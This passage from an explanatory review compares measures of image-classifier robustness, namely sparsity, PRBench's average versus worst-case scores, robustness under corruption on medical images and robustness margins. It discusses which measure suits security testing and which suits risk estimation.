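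If the boundary is flat and many coordinates contribute, a similar calculation for l_infinity gives a sparsity of about n × r/ε. An attacker who can change only a random tenth of the coordinates then has about a tenth of the possible effect on the score.

### Sparsity of trained networks

Olivier and Raj measured sparsity on CIFAR-10, with an epsilon of 0.5 in l_2 and 8/255 in l_infinity. The table shows some of their results. In each defended row, the l_2 and l_infinity results come from separate networks trained with the same method.

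| Network | l_2 robust accuracy | l_2 sparsity | l_infinity robust accuracy | l_infinity sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, undefended | 0% | 0.180 | 0% | 56.8 |
| ResNet-18, basic adversarial training | 67.3% | 0.553 | 47.2% | 277 |
| ResNet-18, a later variant | 76.2% | 0.515 | 57.5% | 209 |
| WideResNet-70-16, adversarial training with augmentation | 80.4% | 0.545 | 65.8% | 202 |
| The same with extra images | 82.3% | 0.581 | 62.9% | 213 |

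The adversarially trained networks had sparsity values from 0.515 to 0.590 in l_2 and from 202 to 277 in l_infinity, far above those of the undefended network. Among the defended networks, however, higher l_infinity robust accuracy often came with lower sparsity, and the network with the highest accuracy had the lowest sparsity.

Olivier and Raj attribute this to the choice of images. They score only images on which the network is vulnerable, since the others have no successful change to find. Suppose a network is vulnerable on four images with sparsities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.5. If better training makes the last image fully robust and changes nothing else, the average falls to 0.4 even though the network has improved. Comparing two networks only on images where both are vulnerable would avoid this problem.

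The selection may also explain why the l_2 scores are so similar. If the margins of the vulnerable images were spread evenly between 0 and ε and every boundary were flat, the average sparsity would be π/2 − 1, or about 0.571. The measured scores are all within 0.06 of this value, so they are little evidence of unusual neighbourhoods.

The l_infinity scores don't fit the flat prediction. Evenly spread margins would give an average of 1,536, several times the measured values. Curvature could explain some of the difference, because a random corner is 55 times as far from the image in l_2 as a change of ε to a single coordinate. The margins may also be unevenly spread. Nobody appears to have tested either explanation.

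Sparsity also gave mixed results for older defences that process the image before classification. JPEG compression, feature squeezing and spatial smoothing all have zero robust accuracy against strong attacks, and none of them raised l_2 sparsity. In l_infinity, JPEG compression raised sparsity from 56.8 to 80.9 and smoothing raised it to 77.7, which Olivier and Raj take as evidence of partial protection. But a defence can also raise the sparsity estimate by making gradients harder to follow, because the restricted attack relies on gradients too. Olivier and Raj used substitute gradients to reduce this risk.

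They also report that every data augmentation method they tried except CutMix raised sparsity in both norms, even without adversarial training. But in their results, Mixup, which blends pairs of images, lowered l_2 sparsity from 0.180 to 0.157 when applied to all the training data.

### Dependence on the radius

Sparsity can still distinguish between networks at large radii, where robust accuracy is zero for all of them. At these radii, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 had more than five times the l_2 sparsity of a normally trained one. Larger margins alone could explain this, even if the boundaries had the same shape. When ε is much larger than the margin r, arcsin(r/ε) is nearly r/ε, so a margin five times as large would give about five times the sparsity.

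For the adversarially trained network, sparsity had a local peak at the radius used in training, so the network looked slightly more vulnerable at somewhat smaller radii. Olivier and Raj suggest that training had removed unsafe changes from the surface of the ball but not from its interior. Sparsity is measured only on the surface, so it can miss unsafe changes inside the ball.

*Exploring the Adversarial Frontier* (2024) criticises sparsity for describing only one perturbation size and argues that computing it over a full range is impractical. It proposes the adversarial hypervolume, which combines a model's confidence under attack across many perturbation sizes. The hypervolume shows how quickly an attacker can reduce the confidence as the perturbation size grows, but it does not measure how much of each ball is unsafe.

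Sparsity varies widely from image to image. On the undefended network, its standard deviation over 100 images was 0.144 in l_2, almost as large as the average. Olivier and Raj take this as a hint that the unsafe set is considerably larger around some images than around others. But they did not compare each image's sparsity with its margin, and differences in margin alone could produce the same spread.

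## Does the choice of measure change which models look robust?

If average and worst-case robustness always ranked networks in the same order, a developer could choose between two networks using whichever measure was easier to compute. Zhang and colleagues built PRBench to compare 229 networks on both measures. The networks span ten architectures, 13 training methods and seven image datasets. The architectures range from a four-layer convolutional network with 1.1 million parameters to a vision transformer with 307 million.

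Their worst-case score is the share of all test images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. They use four attacks, of which AutoAttack is the strongest. For the average, they make 100 randomly changed copies of each correctly classified image and record the share that keep the correct label. They report the mean of this share and the percentage of images for which it reaches 90, 95 or 99 percent. The noise has an l_infinity radius of either 8/255 (0.03 in their tables), the radius used in training, or a larger value of up to 0.12.

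### Training against attacks and training on noise

The table shows some of the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. An epoch is one pass through the training images.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Correct label kept, radius 0.03 | Correct label kept, radius 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | 0% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 3 |
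| CVaR | 89.9% | 0% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 61 |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 99.6% | 94.7% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 160 |

CVaR, Robey and colleagues' method, trains on the worst of a set of random changes. KL-PGD is a form of adversarial training in which the attack searches for the change that most alters the network's probabilities, whatever the true label. AT-PR is a hybrid that attacks each image from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest wholly misclassified region around it.

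Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also makes a network robust to noise, but that training on noise does not make it robust to adversarial attacks. Training on uniform noise lowers clean accuracy by less than one percentage point and makes the network more resistant to noise, but AutoAttack still succeeds on practically every image. Adversarial training improves both kinds of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by 7 to 11 points in these examples. Zhang and colleagues also suggest, as a "bold hypothesis", that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve average robustness.

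The geometry of high-dimensional noise explains why the benefit runs in only one direction. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has a single flat boundary nearby and all pixel values contribute equally to it. To resist every change of up to 8/255 per pixel value, the image must be at least 1.74 from the boundary in l_2. At a distance of just 0.054, uniform noise of the same radius crosses the boundary about 0.13 percent of the time. Noise training then has almost no errors left to correct, although the boundary would need to be 32 times farther away for the image to resist every attack of that size.

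The CVaR network's worst-case score depends heavily on the attack. The network kept 41.8 percent accuracy against a ten-step gradient attack and 33.5 percent against a twenty-step one, but none against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses a different objective. Robey and colleagues report that their own CIFAR-10 network had 0.7 percent accuracy under a gradient attack and 93.8 percent on clean inputs. They also found that allowing a smaller fraction of failures in training raised accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy, so a different setting may explain the different results in PRBench.

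### Which images count

PRBench's noise scores exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise, which removes the most failures from the scores of networks with the lowest clean accuracy.

Multiplying each noise score by the clean accuracy gives the approximate share of all test images classified correctly under noise. It isn't exact because noise sometimes corrects a mistake. One network that Robey and colleagues tested on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, labelled 80.7 percent of the original images correctly and 85.6 percent of the noisy ones.

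| Training method | All images, radius 0.03 | All images, radius 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 79.6% |
| Standard adversarial training | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| KL-PGD | 87.2% | 82.9% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 82.4% |

The ranking reverses at the radius used in training, where the network trained on uniform noise beats the three trained with attacks by 6 to 10 points. At a radius of 0.12, KL-PGD and AT-PR are ahead, but standard adversarial training only ties with training on Gaussian noise.

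The advantage of adversarial training at large radii also shrinks on some bigger networks. With ordinary training, the largest vision transformer in PRBench, which started from pre-trained weights, kept the correct label for 88.1 percent of noisy images at a radius of 0.12, compared with 97.0 to 97.7 percent for its five adversarially trained versions. Over all test images, however, the ordinary version scored about 86.7 percent and the adversarially trained versions 81.4 to 85.6 percent.

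A score over correctly classified images is still useful because it measures how many correct answers noise destroys, but it tests each network on different images. An adversarially trained network that classifies 84 percent of images correctly is probably right on the easier ones. At 0.03, noise makes the ordinary ResNet-18 lose correct answers on 2.2 percent of the whole test set. The adversarially trained network's error rate without noise is 11 points higher, so it could already be wrong on all of those images. This difference in images can't explain the gap at 0.12, where the ordinary network loses correct answers on about half of the test set. Scoring two networks only on images that both classify correctly would remove the problem at every radius.

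The choice of images also affects PRBench's finding that noise training generalises better. Zhang and colleagues report that the noise score at 0.03 is 11.4 points higher on the training images than on the test images for standard adversarial training, and 4.8 points higher for training on uniform noise. But the test scores are above 99 percent, so the training scores cannot be that much higher on the same scale. The gaps were probably calculated over all images, in which case they partly reflect higher clean accuracy on the training images, which is ordinary overfitting.

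### Are the two kinds of robustness correlated?

Olivier and Raj write that Robey and colleagues showed that probabilistic and adversarial robustness are "largely uncorrelated". This seems to contradict PRBench, where adversarial training improves both. Robey and colleagues don't give a correlation in their main text, but one can calculate it from their results for ten CIFAR-10 networks and compare it with the correlation for the ten ResNet-18 networks in PRBench's main CIFAR-10 comparison.

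The next table shows the correlation between accuracy under attack and each noise score. A value of 1 means the two rise together in a straight line, 0 means they have no linear relationship, and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises. Robey and colleagues score all test images, while Zhang and colleagues score only the correctly classified ones. For the other column in each row, the scores were converted by dividing Robey and colleagues' scores by clean accuracy and multiplying Zhang and colleagues' scores by it.

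| Networks and noise score | Correctly classified images | All images |
|---|---|---|
| Robey and colleagues, mean accuracy, radius 8/255 | 0.65 | −0.83 |
| Robey and colleagues, share of images with at least 99% of noisy copies correct, radius 8/255 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Zhang and colleagues, mean accuracy, radius 0.03 | 0.80 | −0.79 |
| Zhang and colleagues, mean accuracy, radius 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.82 |

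Most of the conflict comes from the choice of images. The correlation of 0.16 is for the measure that Robey and colleagues emphasise, and it fits Olivier and Raj's description. Dividing the same scores by clean accuracy raises the correlation to 0.84. The two sets of networks give very similar results for mean accuracy at the smaller radius. There, the correlation over all images is strongly negative because adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

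The correlation also depends on the radius, rising from −0.79 at a radius of 0.03 to 0.82 at 0.12 over all images in PRBench. At the smaller radius, noise causes few errors and clean accuracy determines most of the score. At the larger radius, the networks differ mainly in how well they withstand the noise.

The correlation also depends on which networks are included. It would rise from 0.16 to 0.68 without the network that Robey and colleagues trained with their own method, which has the highest noise score of the ten and the lowest accuracy under attack. Adding more networks of that kind would lower the correlation, and adding more adversarially trained ones could raise it.

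The type of noise explains much less. Both teams used uniform noise for these scores. In PRBench's separate tests of the ResNet-18 with Gaussian and Laplace noise, the adversarially trained version also kept the most labels correct.

Some of the comparisons are uninformative because the models all score near the maximum on one measure, which leaves little variation to correlate with any other measure. On MNIST, Robey and colleagues tested nine networks whose accuracy under attack ranged from 0.01 to 94.8 percent, but the share of images with at least 90 percent of noisy copies classified correctly ranged only from 97.2 to 99.3 percent.

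The overall correlations also don't show how the measures relate among networks of the same kind. They mostly compare two groups, because accuracy under attack is either close to zero or above 40 percent for nearly all of these networks. Among the seven PRBench networks trained with attacks, the correlation between AutoAttack accuracy and the published noise score is −0.65 at 0.03 and −0.60 at 0.12. Seven networks are too few to establish a trend, but these results don't support using AutoAttack to choose the network in this group that handles noise best.

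### Medical images and natural corruptions

Uniform noise is a poor model of the image defects that microscopes and cameras produce. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, from July 2026, replaces it with six kinds of natural corruption. The study compares a ResNet-18 with the deeper ResNet-50 on PathMNIST, a set of 107,180 images of colorectal tissue in nine classes, with 7,180 reserved for testing.

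The ResNet-18 classified 90.7 percent of the clean test images correctly. The table shows the probabilistic robustness of the ResNet-18 and the ResNet-50 under four of the corruptions.

| Corruption | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 40.2% | 40.7% |
| Defocus | 66.0% | 72.3% |
| Higher brightness | 62.8% | 67.9% |
| Lower brightness | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| Changed colour saturation | 77.0% | 76.9% |

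The deeper network, the ResNet-50, had higher clean accuracy and was clearly better under higher brightness and under defocus, where it led by six points. The two networks were almost equal under motion blur and changed saturation, so a comparison based only on saturation would give no reason to prefer the ResNet-50.

These scores are far below the 97.6 percent that the ordinary CIFAR-10 network achieved under uniform noise of 8/255. The datasets differ, so the scores are not directly comparable, but blur and brightness change many pixels together, like the rotations described earlier. The paper doesn't state how strong each corruption was, so a hospital cannot tell whether its own equipment would cause as many errors.

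The paper argues that the average is more practical than the worst case for assessing medical systems. Its experiments support only the narrower conclusion that clean accuracy greatly overstates performance on corrupted images. They include no attacks or adversarially trained networks, so they cannot show whether a worst-case test would have ranked these two networks differently.

### Reporting every margin

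Bosman and colleagues responded differently to the weaknesses of robust accuracy at a single epsilon. For the MNIST networks described earlier, they kept the worst case but reported the margin of every test image. They also found that adversarial training usually shifts the whole distribution of margins upwards, and that the distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly. Robustness to small changes therefore seems to carry over to new images on these networks, at least for the images as a group.

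Full distributions are hard to use for choosing between many networks, so Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Robustness Margin*, reduce each one to a single number. The user chooses what share of correctly classified images may fail to be robust, such as 5 percent, and the measure is the largest epsilon at which the share of failures stays within that limit. Despite its name, this "robustness margin" describes a whole dataset, not a single input. To find it, one fixes the robust accuracy and looks up epsilon on the curve, rather than the other way round.

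Kielhöfer and colleagues argue that engineers already know how to set an acceptable failure rate, whereas choosing epsilon takes expertise in verification. But the choice of failure rate can affect how networks rank. If the curves of two networks cross, one network can have the larger value at a failure rate of 5 percent and the other at 20 percent.

With this measure, verifying only about 200 images was enough to identify the more robust of two networks reliably, without assuming anything about the shape of the margin distribution. Assuming that the margins follow a log-normal distribution reduced this to about 100. However, Bosman and colleagues found that the margins of most of their adversarially trained networks do not follow that distribution, so the estimate from the smaller sample may be unreliable for such networks.

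Even the complete distribution of margins contains no information about the shape of any neighbourhood. The earlier one-pixel and all-pixel models, for example, could have identical margin distributions despite their very different unsafe shares. Bosman and colleagues define a "robustness distribution" broadly enough to include other measures, so one could also plot the distribution of unsafe shares. But two separate plots would not show which unsafe share belongs to which margin, so readers would still need both numbers for each image.

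### Which measure suits which use?

Security researchers use the worst case because an attacker does not choose changes at random. The CIFAR-10 network that Robey and colleagues trained with their own method did well under noise but failed almost completely under attack, and its owner could not have predicted this from the noise score. Security researchers also insist on strong attacks, because many defences have passed weak tests and then failed. The CVaR network in PRBench would have seemed moderately secure if Zhang and colleagues had stopped at the ten-step attack.

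Olivier and Raj reply that worst-case accuracy favours defences that work completely for some images over defences that work partially for all of them. A partial defence may still help where harmful changes are harder to craft than they are on research datasets, and it could complement another defence that removes different changes. This is a good reason to keep studying partial defences, but a weaker reason to rely on one, because an attacker who can follow the network's gradients may succeed even if only a few harmful changes remain.

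Where nobody is attacking, choosing a model by its worst-case robustness can be a mistake. In PRBench, the ResNet-18 trained on uniform noise makes about 7 errors per 100 noisy images at a radius of 0.03, and the one with standard adversarial training makes about 16. A developer who chose between them by AutoAttack would pick the adversarially trained model and get more than twice as many errors on noisy images. Zhang and colleagues say that many applications need only keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. They call the risk that remains "residual risk", and a probability is the natural way to express it.

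Such a probability is only as reliable as the noise distribution used to calculate it. Suppose a laboratory's corrupted images all have either motion blur or changed saturation, at the strengths used in the medical study. The ResNet-18's score would be about 73 percent if one in ten had motion blur and about 44 percent if nine in ten did. The laboratory would have to measure the proportion of images with each corruption before it could use the score to estimate risk.

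Small samples also make the average imprecise for a particular image. If 100 random changes cause no failure, up to 4.5 percent of all such changes could still cause one, at 99 percent confidence. The mean over thousands of images is much more precise, but a safety case may depend on a particular kind of input, or on failures too rare to appear in PRBench's samples.

Han and colleagues also suggest using the average to debug and understand models. A developer can use it to find images whose surroundings are mostly misclassified, which the margin does not reveal. The noise distribution doesn't have to be realistic for this purpose, as long as the developer applies the same one to every image and treats the result as a description of the model, not a forecast of failures.

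But the average doesn't show which altered images the model gets wrong. A successful attack gives the developer a specific altered image to inspect, even when the unsafe region is too small for sampling to find. If the region is large, random samples also provide examples and show which wrong labels are common nearby. A developer investigating a misclassified tissue image could start with random samples to see how widespread the error is, then use an attack to look for failures that the samples missed.
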